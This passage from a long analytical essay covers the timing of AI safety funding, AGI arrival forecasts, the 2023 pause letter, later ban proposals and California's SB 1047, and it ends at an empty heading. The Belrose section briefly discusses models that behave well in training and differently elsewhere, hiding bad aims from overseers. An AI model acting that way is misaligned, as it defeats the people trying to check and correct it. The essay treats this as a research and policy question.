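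In all the model's results, the heaviest spending begins only after the most likely year of arrival. That year can come very early, which makes the result less strange than it seemed to one commenter, who wondered whether it refuted the model. For the 2040 case, the model uses a distribution with a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 and 75% by 2060. This distribution peaks around 2027, when the cumulative chance of arrival is only about 13%. After the peak, the chance of arrival in any given year falls slowly while capacity grows by 20% or more a year, so waiting is still worthwhile. The growth rate is the weak point, because a movement that stopped growing would not have this reason to wait. Cook and Corlouer also admitted that their distribution gives very little weight to the first few years.

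### An earlier model that spends less

Michael Dickens, who writes about when donors should give, had earlier built a simpler model that recommended slower spending. In it, donors decide once a decade how much of their capital to spend on safety research, without knowing when AGI will arrive or how much research will be enough. Everyone dies if AGI arrives before they have funded enough. Otherwise, they can spend the remaining money on other good things.

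If the median arrival date is about 2050, spending under the best plan peaks at around 30% of capital per decade, or 3% a year. If the median is a century away, donors should spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year. Even if it is ten years away, they should spend only 5% a year in the first decade.

Dickens's donors want money left over after AGI arrives, while Cook and Corlouer's funder has no use for leftover money. In an earlier draft of Dickens's model, leftover money had no value, and the donors spent much more per decade, sometimes everything. He thought this made the question trivial, because people who can buy only one thing will obviously spend a lot on it. His donors can also turn any sum into research instantly, so they lose nothing by waiting and then spending in bulk. In Cook and Corlouer's equations, a late burst of spending is very inefficient. Earlier arrival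 calls for faster spending in both models, but much of the gap between 3% and 12% comes from their different assumptions about what money is for and how quickly people can use it.

### The fund that disappeared

Cook and Corlouer named Open Philanthropy and the FTX Foundation as crucial to funding this work. The FTX Foundation depended on the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The exchange filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, less than three weeks after Cook and Corlouer published.

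His wealth made up $17 billion of the $32.3 billion they had counted as available to effective altruism. The movement's money had apparently grown by 21% a year since 2015, but without his fortune the figure is about 7%. The loss also mattered for safety, since halving the starting fund in their sensitivity test lowers U from 0.317 to 0.219. That 31% fall is larger than most of the gains available from choosing a better schedule.

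The collapse shows a risk of saving that the main model leaves out by assuming the fund grows smoothly every year, although the randomised version did let the fund lose value. If a fund grows by 20% a year but has a 10% chance each year of disappearing, its average growth is 8%. That favours spending sooner, or at least not keeping savings in one company.

Under the same equations, however, the donors who remained should spend a smaller share each year, because a smaller fund that grows more slowly has further to go before it reaches the steep part of the curve. It is also unclear how much more of FTX's money faster spending would have put to use. The FTX Future Fund, the part of the foundation that paid for such work, had granted about $31 million for AI risk. Spending 12% a year of the share that Cook and Corlouer attributed to AI would have provided about $200 million. But creditors of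 a bankrupt donor can demand recent gifts back, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, so much of this money was never his to give.

### Which arrival date to prepare for

A spending rate doesn't determine what the money should buy. Work that suits AI arriving in three years, such as detailed plans based on existing techniques, may be of little use if AI arrives in twenty. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compared AI arriving within twenty years ("soon") with AI arriving in the fifty years after that ("later"). He argued that people should give early arrival more attention than its probability alone would justify.

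His argument depends on diminishing returns. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he thought, the chance of solving it grows roughly with the logarithm of the effort, so each doubling of effort adds about the same amount. An extra hour is then worth half as much if twice as many hours go into the problem overall. If AI comes later, many people will have decades to work on it. If it comes soon, today's few researchers are the only ones who can help. The value of an hour spent on early arrival, relative to one spent on later arrival, is

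(relative probability) × (relative foresight) × (how many times more work the later problem will receive).

Cotton-Barratt collected guesses from colleagues at the institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3, so an hour aimed at early arrival was worth about three times as much as one aimed at later arrival, even though early arrival was much less likely. Multiplying the lowest guesses for each factor gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153.

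He also tried the opposite assumption, that work on a problem attracts more work in proportion. Adding 1% to the effort so far then leaves the total 1% higher from then on, so the value of extra work depends on how much people have already done. The median guess was that later arrival had already received three times as much work as early arrival, so an extra hour would increase the work on early arrival by three times as large a percentage. Multiplying by the relative probability of early arrival gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on later arrival about 1.5 times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two assumptions and leaned slightly towards more work on early arrival. He thought people probably neglected it because they don't like to spend twenty years on something that will most likely look foolish afterwards.

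His "soon" period ends in 2035, and many forecasters now think transformative AI is about as likely to arrive in that period as in any later one. If the two periods were equally likely and his other medians still held, the first calculation would give 15 instead of 3.3. Those medians may not hold, because far more people and money have gone into the near-term problem since 2015.

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Mia Taylor of Forethought, challenges the idea that preparing for early arrival should take priority. It compares how much good a person could do if AI research were fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each date is. MacAskill and Taylor accept that an AI takeover is more likely if AI arrives early, and that fewer people would be working to prevent it. But the value of preventing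 a takeover depends on how good the future would then be, and that future may go badly for other reasons.

They estimated how good it would be by multiplying four probabilities: the chances of avoiding a world ruled by fewer than twenty people, avoiding other catastrophes such as a great war, having enough people with good values in charge, and those people not going astray as they reflect and bargain. For 2035, Taylor's estimates were 0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.27.

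| Value of a future without AI takeover | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor's estimate | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill's estimate | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

(Taylor's own probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which does not change the order.) They think very early arrival makes a seizure of power more likely because everything happens so fast, and late arrival gives authoritarian governments, especially China's, more time to catch up. By these numbers, a person should focus on 2027 only if she could reduce takeover risk by 30% to 50% more for 2027 than for 2035.

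MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policy specialists may well meet this condition, because they can start work today. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively in two years, when new organisations have no time to grow. With more time, a funder might also be able to pay for thousands of AI researchers that people can control. MacAskill and Taylor therefore advise funders to prepare for dates nearer 2035, and people who want to improve the future in other ways to look as far ahead as 2045.

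The point about spending capacity seems stronger than the estimates of value. MacAskill and Taylor differ by a factor of three or more on how likely good values are to prevail, and they write that on another day they might have ranked 2027 highest. The estimates also depend heavily on the claim that China gains with time, which one reader complained they had hardly explained. The distinction between workers and money does not depend on these estimates, and it is consistent with the objection Cook and Corlouer's readers raised about the supply of good projects.

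### Planning for every credible date

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), written twelve years after his essay on the timing of labour, Ord argues that planners should spread probability over a wide range of years rather than pick a date for transformative AI. He reasons that well-informed people disagree about when it will arrive, and most of them are individually very uncertain.

Kokotajlo's own forecast at that time illustrates this. His most likely year for AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of its arriving by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance of its arriving after 2050. Divided by US presidential term, the forecast gives 28% for the then-current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for all later ones. On this forecast, a planner who prepares only for the most likely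 term has a 65% chance of being wrong.

Ord warned officials not to treat uncertainty about the arrival date as permission to believe whichever date is convenient. He also warned them not to wait for the uncertainty to clear, because he expected that to happen only when it was too late for anything but crude measures. He wanted governments to insure themselves against early arrival. But he suspected that AI safety professionals had gone further and were betting on early arrival, and so were neglecting projects that need five years or more, such as founding a research field or training students.

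Ord's example is a book that takes five years to have an effect. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. A project that was several times better than the alternatives can still be the best choice after that loss. For somebody who puts the chance at 65%, the book keeps only 35% of its value, and it would have to be almost three times as good as a quick project to match it. Ord's advice therefore depends on his probabilities as well as his open-mindedness. He also conceded, like Cotton-Barratt, that direct work on safety is worth more while few people are doing it.

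Another reason to avoid naming a year is that people may dismiss concerns about transformative AI if it hasn't arrived by then. Ord expected that in 2027 some people would call the whole concern discredited, because the press had reported *AI 2027* as a firm prediction.

### Forecasts in 2026

Forecasters mean different things by the arrival of powerful AI, so their dates are only roughly comparable.

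| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What arrives | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than the world's best human researchers with no AI | Probably during 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, as Ord reports him | 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030 |
| Ord | 2026 | AI that could take over if its aims were bad, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years |
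| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | 2025 | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

The earliest date comes from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They relied on METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of this acceleration came from AI itself. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. At the low end, the same method gives a speedup from AI of only about 1.2 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would overturn the conclusion.

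The AI Futures Project's forecasts have swung widely. Its December 2025 model predicted AI able to develop software almost unaided in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, according to 一色's Japanese trade-press column *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. By April, Lifland's forecast for the coding milestone had moved earlier by about as much as Kokotajlo's, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In July, after a preliminary check, the project raised its estimate of the pace of progress to about 75% of that in *AI 2027*.

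Part of the change in the forecast dates came from changes in method. The group had extrapolated the length of coding task that AI can complete, but nobody knows how long those tasks would have to be before AI could replace a company's programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds programmers up. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. The method estimates how long that gain takes to double and continues the trend. In August this moved their dates only slightly earlier. Three months later, METR's estimate moved them much further.

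A funder who had reset the budget after each update would have slowed spending in December and sped it up again by April. Projects and staff cannot follow such changes, which is a practical argument for Ord's broad range even if the latest forecast proves right. The choice is also less stark because people can use only so much money well. Someone who expects AI in 2027 should pay for every good project that can start at once, and will probably still have money left to prepare for later dates.

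The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows progress by much. Cook and Corlouer assumed that a funder can only guess the arrival date, and thought money could do little to delay AI's arrival, especially if it was near. If a slowdown is possible, the best use of a fund may be to help cause one, and the arrival date would then depend partly on how the money is spent.

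## The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

Five months after Cook and Corlouer published their model, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, tried to delay the arrival of AGI. OpenAI had released GPT-4, the most capable language model the public had yet seen, on 14 March 2023. Two weeks later, the institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI laboratory to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

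### What the signatories wanted

The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause that included all the main developers, and asked governments to impose one if the developers did not act quickly. Developers could keep selling existing systems and doing other AI research. During the pause, they and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The rules were meant to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also asked for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

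The signatories feared floods of propaganda, the loss of most jobs and eventually the loss of control over civilisation. They argued that unelected technology leaders should not decide whether to take these risks, and that companies were racing to build systems that even their makers could not understand or reliably control.

The letter based its timing on OpenAI's own words. A month earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, had written in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the leading developers to limit how fast they increased computing power. The letter responded: "We agree. That point is now." Apart from the speed of recent progress and the lack of planning, it gave little reason for acting in 2023 rather than 2025.

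Two days after the letter became public, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained what "more powerful than GPT-4" could mean in practice. Regulators could use the total computation in a training run as a rough measure of a model's power, and stop runs above a threshold. The institute admitted its wider programme would take much longer than six months. It hoped the pause would let rival companies agree on how to proceed, and suspected their leaders wanted to stop but felt unable to do so alone.

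Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, and the count reached 27,565 by 5 May. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Elon Musk. Soares of MIRI and three research scientists at DeepMind also signed. Some other names were false, because people shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready to check signatures.

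### What companies and governments did

No leading company announced a pause. In April Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so the pause would have changed little for OpenAI at first. Google, however, said in May that its Gemini model was in training, and in December it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. Musk registered a new AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter and launched it in July.

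Governments did not impose a moratorium either, but they became much more active. The White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven companies in July. In October President Biden ordered developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations, roughly five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November. The letter probably helped, but ChatGPT had already alarmed many people, so nobody can say how much of this would have happened anyway. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

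### The overhang argument

One objection to the letter was that a pause creates an overhang of unused computing power or ideas. Altman had made a similar argument in an essay before the letter appeared. He thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly, partly because it would have less spare computing power to exploit. One reader of the essay later found it hard to reconcile this with Altman's efforts to raise money for chip factories, which would add to the supply of computing power.

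Jeffrey Heninger described the mechanism in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* Suppose governments ban all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lift the ban completely. Chips improve in the meantime, so developers can immediately train far larger models. Progress is then very fast until AI catches up with where it would have been without the ban. Safety researchers have less time with each new generation of models, and the public has less time to get used to it. Heninger accepted that if people knew this would happen, it might be better not to pause.

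The size of the overhang depends heavily on the length of the pause. The computing power that a dollar buys has doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate it grows sixteenfold in ten years and fourfold in five, but by only 15% in six months. Companies would also keep buying chips, which matters more. If the computing power used to train the largest models grows about fourfold a year, as Epoch has estimated, the amount available for the next model would double during a six-month pause. That is a small increase compared with the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took roughly seventy times as much computation. The overhang argument is therefore weak against the pause the letter requested and much stronger against a ban lasting a decade.

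Heninger looked for overhangs in other technologies that depend on one important input, as vehicles depend on engines, and concluded that overhangs are uncommon. Land speed records showed some catching up, but it did not last, and few people put much effort into breaking them. The American navy's growth between the world wars looked somewhat similar, though international politics probably explains it better. One objection to AI Impacts' argument is that progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause. Progress in AI may depend mainly on computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone trains large models. This is a good reason not to rely much on the history of other technologies to rule out an overhang in AI.

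### What a year now is worth later

Paul Christiano, who had helped develop learning from human feedback, made a more general argument comparing the value of time at different stages. In early 2023 the AI company Conjecture, whose head later signed the letter, criticised him in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* for playing down the harm of speeding up AI. Christiano replied that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later. If AI looks a year more advanced today, he suggested, transformative AI might arrive only half a year sooner, because building products, training staff and increasing investment also take time.

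He then estimated that speeding up loses a year now and gains half a year later. If later years are worth twice as much as present ones, the loss and the gain cancel out.

The same calculation applies to a pause, with the signs reversed. Suppose that a one-year pause gains a year now, but that faster progress afterwards takes back a fraction r of a year, and that a later year is worth v times as much as a present one. The net gain, measured in present years, is

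1 − r × v.

| Share of the year lost again later (r) | Later years worth the same | Worth twice as much | Worth four times as much | Worth ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.75 | +0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.5 | −2 | −6.5 |

A pause can therefore delay AI and still do harm, if it adds time when time is less useful and loses time when it is more useful. Christiano thought most of the safety community's current work was worth less than a tenth of work done close to a catastrophe, which is close to the figure Ord gave in 2014. Taken alone, that estimate would put an early pause in the last column. But time is also useful for things other than safety research, and Christiano still thought that by 2023 faster progress was probably harmful. He thought it had stopped being beneficial around the time of GPT-3, in 2020. He said he might change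 his mind if it turned out that really good safety work began only when researchers had dangerous systems to study.

The half-year is the least certain part of the calculation. One reader had examined past advances in AI and other technologies and found no sign that progress slows after a large one, though the data were few and the analysis rough. If so, a pause would not speed up later progress much either, and r would be close to zero. Conjecture also doubted that every advance would soon have been found by someone else anyway. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. For a few years only a small circle of users knew about it, and laboratories began training models to do it only after it became widely known. A delay does less harm if progress depends on chance discoveries like this one.

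Conjecture went too far in claiming that a small advance now grows into a much larger one later. A reader pointed out that if AI ability grows exponentially, a discovery equal to one month of everybody else's progress brings every later stage forward by only one month. By the same reasoning, a six-month pause in steady exponential growth delays later stages by at most six months.

### Spending a pause too soon

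Other critics of an early pause worried about political capital. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists the objection that campaigning for slower progress turns safety advocates against AI researchers, whose friendship helps get safety taken seriously inside the laboratories. Criticism may also discourage the most careful companies, so that reckless ones develop transformative AI first. Campaigners could lose credibility if nothing terrible happened soon afterwards.

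The early evidence was mixed, since the letter won a hearing for its side but also gave its opponents something to organise against. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which suggests that the letter had not made them hostile to the subject. *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, noted a Fox News report that Democrats and Republicans were uniting around calls for regulation. It also noted how quickly the economist Tyler Cowen had publicised every opponent of a pause he could find.

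A pause can also use up a lead. Suppose that careful developers are two years ahead of careless ones who will not stop. The careful developers can wait almost two years in total without falling behind, and most of the benefit comes from waiting just before AI becomes dangerous, when there are advanced systems to test. A six-month pause in 2023 would use a quarter of this lead at the stage of GPT-4. The institute answered that a pause would include everyone able to train such models, and that six months was too short for anyone else to catch up. This answer depends on the pause being verifiable, and nobody in 2023 had a working way to verify it.

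### Belrose's case against any realistic pause

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum held a week-long debate on pausing AI. The organisers could find nobody to defend a simple six-month pause, although many of the participants had signed the letter. In the most discussed contribution, *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose opposed any pause, arguing that it would make safety research worse, make a sudden jump in capabilities more likely, and drive AI development underground or abroad.

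She first argued that people almost never get a complicated system right on the first attempt. They build it, see what goes wrong and correct it. A pause would confine researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought already did what people wanted about as well as it could. She saw the years before GPT-3 as an accidental pause, when safety researchers had no general system to study. In her view, their theories from those years had mostly failed, and some had misled people.

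The comparison is weaker than it looks. MIRI's early researchers had nothing to experiment on, but researchers in a 2023 pause would have had GPT-4. It was two weeks old when the letter came out, and hardly anyone outside OpenAI had studied it, so after six months they would still have had more to learn from it. But a ten-year pause might well have produced the stagnation she feared.

Belrose was also optimistic about control. Engineers can read and adjust every connection in a neural network, which nobody can do with a child's brain. They train the network by repeatedly adjusting those connections in whatever direction most improves its score. She thought this process would almost certainly remove a secret plan to kill people, because such a plan does nothing to improve the score. Her critics replied that a model might behave well in training because good behaviour is useful there, and behave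 differently elsewhere. They added that nobody had tools good enough to tell such a model from a trustworthy one. Whether her conclusion follows depends largely on who is right about this, since she thought nearly all the danger came from sudden jumps, which leave no time to correct mistakes. Somebody who expects hidden bad aims to survive training has much more reason to stop.

Belrose also objected to the kind of pause she expected governments to adopt, which would cover only some Western countries and leave out chip research, because graphics chips have too many other uses. She predicted that the researchers who cared least about safety would work remotely for laboratories abroad, while companies at home would exploit loopholes, for instance by building a model with fewer parameters than GPT-4 that used them more efficiently. As other countries caught up, politicians would hurry to end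 the pause, and all the accumulated computing power would come into use at once. She also opposed a worldwide pause, because she feared that a body strong enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny.

Some participants defended a national pause as a stop-gap until countries agreed on international rules. Belrose replied that calling the pause a stop-gap would not produce those rules, and asked whether the pause would be worse than nothing if countries never agreed on them. This is a fair challenge to any pause that relies on a later agreement, but it is weaker against a pause with a fixed end date, which expires even if diplomacy fails.

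### Reasons to stop before it is necessary

Those who wanted to act in 2023 answered that a good pause when the danger is near will not happen without preparation. *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023), by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, endorsed David Manheim's view that people "absolutely cannot delay responding" and favoured an agreement between countries and international companies. Such an agreement needs a definition of what must stop, a way to check that it has stopped, and officials who have done this before. A short pause while the stakes are low would show which of these is missing.

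The institute's precedent was biologists' voluntary halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They stopped in 1974, agreed on rules at a 1975 meeting in Asilomar, California, and then resumed. It is a good example of an early pause that ended once it had achieved its purpose. But the biologists were not racing to sell products, and they had far less money at stake.

A pause was also likely to get harder. One supporter thought it feasible in 2023 because only a few organisations could train a model like GPT-4, and doubted that this would still be true a year later. Investment also entrenches a technology, as Collingridge described. Someone else who had encouraged the letter wrote in response to Mowshowitz's *On the FLI Open Letter* that he hoped to create common knowledge that many people were afraid of what came after GPT-4. In Yudkowsky's terms, he wanted the letter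 to serve partly as a fire alarm.

Nobody can identify the last safe moment in advance, either. A developer that wants to stop just before AI becomes dangerous has to know how close the danger is and how far behind its rivals are. Stopping a year too soon would waste some of its lead, but it might be unable to recover from stopping even a month too late.

These replies do not show that the early pause itself would have achieved much. Suppose a six-month pause in 2023 was worth 1 and a pause just before the danger is worth 10. The late pause is still the better aim if it has more than a 10% chance of happening. But if practising in 2023 would have raised that chance from 30% to 40%, it would have added another 1, as much as the early pause was worth. If a clumsy pause had discredited the idea and lowered the chance from 30% to 20%, that loss would have cancelled the early pause's benefit.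 The case for pausing in 2023 therefore depends mainly on how it would have affected later pauses, which the letter hardly discussed.

### The letter in hindsight

METR measures an AI model's ability by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. GPT-4 manages tasks of about 3.5 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in 2026, manages tasks of at least 16 hours, and METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond that length. The increase is at least 270-fold in three years, or at least one doubling every four and a half months.

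This is strong evidence that the signatories asked for a pause well before AI could do long pieces of work by itself. A model slightly better than GPT-4 could not have run a company or carried out a research project, and the models of the next two years caused no catastrophe. The letter came too early to gain time close to the danger. If a pause had delayed everything by exactly six months, the best model of early 2026 would have managed tasks of about six hours instead of sixteen. That is a real difference, but at the same pace of progress, models would have reached sixteen hours six months later.

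The figures cannot show that the signatories were unreasonable. METR introduced this measure only in 2025, and nobody in March 2023 knew how fast AI would progress over the next three years. Task length also does not measure danger, such as whether a model has bad aims or how it behaves when nobody is watching, and success half the time is too unreliable for many kinds of work. It also cannot show what companies and governments would have built during a pause. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies wrote in 2026 that the world still lacked the tools to slow progress across the industry. Three years of faster progress had not produced those tools, and a six-month pause in 2023 might not have either, but the work could have started then.

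### The bans proposed in 2025

Yudkowsky refused to sign the 2023 letter because he thought it asked for too little. By 2025, many of its signatories were also asking for more, and they no longer specified a number of months.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), published in March, proposed that governments prevent AGI and superintelligence while encouraging less dangerous AI. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, would ban systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He would allow systems that lack at least one of the three, such as a program that excels at designing drugs but does nothing else. Governments would track the computing power developers use and cap it, partly through security features in the chips. The caps would apply to running models as well as training them, and Aguirre thought they could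 be enforced because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Developers of the most dangerous systems would also be strictly liable for harm.

In September Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book calling for a worldwide halt to work that leads towards superintelligence. They wanted international monitors to oversee collections of advanced chips, and suggested a threshold as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. They also wanted to outlaw research into more efficient training methods, and accepted that governments might have to destroy a data centre whose owners defied the ban.

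The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* followed in October. The single-sentence statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, and more than 100,000 people eventually signed it. They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

| Proposal | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|
| The 2023 letter | At least six months have passed, and developers can be confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable |
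| Aguirre | Scientific understanding and governance are good enough to proceed safely, and humanity as a whole decides to |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | People understand how to make superintelligence safe, with no set date or test |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | There is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support |

A condition is safer than a fixed term, but somebody has to decide when it has been met. Polls or votes can measure public support fairly well. "Broad scientific consensus" is harder to measure, because AI researchers disagree about the risk, and a determined minority could block agreement for decades. Aguirre's condition would require a method of deciding for all of humanity, and no such method exists. Yudkowsky and Soares hoped that people might eventually solve the problem by making humans more intelligent, which could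 take generations.

The stronger form of the overhang argument also applies to conditions with no end date, since chips could provide sixteen times as much computing power per dollar after ten years. The 2025 proposals partly answer it. Yudkowsky and Soares would restrict chips and efficiency research, the two main sources of an overhang, but their ban would therefore affect much more of ordinary computing. Aguirre's limit on running models would prevent anyone from suddenly using the accumulated computing power. But if algorithms kept improving, the same limit would allow more capable AI each year, so governments would have to keep lowering it.

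As with Goertzel's AI Nanny, researchers must also be able to gather evidence of safety while the ban lasts. Aguirre's version gives them the most opportunity to do this, because work on weaker and narrower systems would continue. That work would not settle whether methods that control those systems also control a superintelligence. This is one reason Bostrom's 2026 model places the pause after AGI exists.

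## Laws written before the harm: California and the European Union

While campaigners asked for pauses and bans, legislators were drafting narrower rules. They faced the same problem of timing, because the harms that worried them most had not yet happened. California's legislature passed a strict bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed, and then a milder one that became law in 2025. The European Union had started work on its law in 2021 and had to add to it before it was finished, because powerful language models had arrived.

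### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, which the legislature passed at the end of August 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and versions of those models trained further at a cost of more than $10 million. The 10^26 threshold, also used in President Biden's 2023 order, was well above the estimated training compute of GPT-4, so the bill applied mainly to models that did not yet exist.

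Before training began, a developer had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down completely and promptly, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company was following it. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and keep records that would let someone else repeat the tests. If the risk of such harm was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model.

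Critical harms included the use of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons to cause mass casualties, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Comparable damage by an AI acting with little human supervision also counted if a human doing the same would have committed a serious crime. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count.

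Developers would have had to hire outside auditors every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers able to train a covered model. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or put the public in imminent danger, the state could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations.

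From 2027, the bill would have had a state agency revise the 10^26 threshold every year, subject to approval by a nine-member board that included experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. Collingridge recommended this sort of correction, although here it applied only to which models the bill covered, not to the duties it imposed.

### The charge of regulating a hypothetical danger

Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that OpenAI and many people in Silicon Valley opposed the bill. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, said it would have stifled innovation. Other critics thought it addressed the wrong dangers. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, complained that it concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as misinformation and discrimination.

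The charge was accurate in that no AI model had caused a critical harm. But a law to prevent a first catastrophe has to be passed before one happens, so the lack of past harm was not a sufficient objection. The critics also needed to show that the evidence was too weak to justify these particular duties.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory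 analysis" of AI systems, meaning evidence about how their abilities were developing.

His point about small models is a better argument for a wider law than for no law. His point about settings is stronger for everyday uses, since a model that summarises restaurant reviews needs little supervision. It is much weaker for the harms SB 1047 listed, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon can use an ordinary chatbot at home, and a thief who copies a model takes all its abilities at once.

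### The evidence dilemma

Newsom asked three academics to study the question: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. Their group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. The report started from the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts wrote under Yoshua Bengio's leadership.

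The international experts described an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt ineffective or unnecessary measures, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, and may make it impossible to reduce the risk if AI abilities jump suddenly. This is a version of Collingridge's dilemma about evidence in particular, and it adds the worry that the change from too early to too late could be abrupt.

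Bommasani and colleagues proposed two ways to make the dilemma less severe. The first is to accept more kinds of evidence than observed harm. People can predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode, and governments can likewise use simulations, deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, and comparisons with earlier technologies. The second is to pass laws that produce evidence. These can require developers to publish how they test their models, protect employees who report dangers, give outside researchers access, and create records of incidents. Such laws burden developers less than a restriction would if the danger turns out to be small, and they leave legislators better informed if it is large.

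The case for laws that produce evidence is that companies may know of a harm and not tell legislators. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed it. In public the companies emphasised doubt, and American cigarette packets carried no warning until 1966, when a single line was added. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. In both cases legislators could have waited decades without learning what the companies knew.

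The internet is a better example of how delay can make a repair difficult. Its designers wrote the early protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It spread out of his control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. The courts punished Morris, but the weaknesses remained. By then the network was growing into a commercial system, and its many users and suppliers depended on the old design.

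These are persuasive examples of late action, but because all three dangers proved real, they cannot show how often early warnings are mistaken or what is lost by acting on a mistaken one. Bommasani and colleagues partly allow for this by recommending that governments consider marginal risk, the danger an AI model adds to what people can already do with older tools such as search engines.

### What changed in a year

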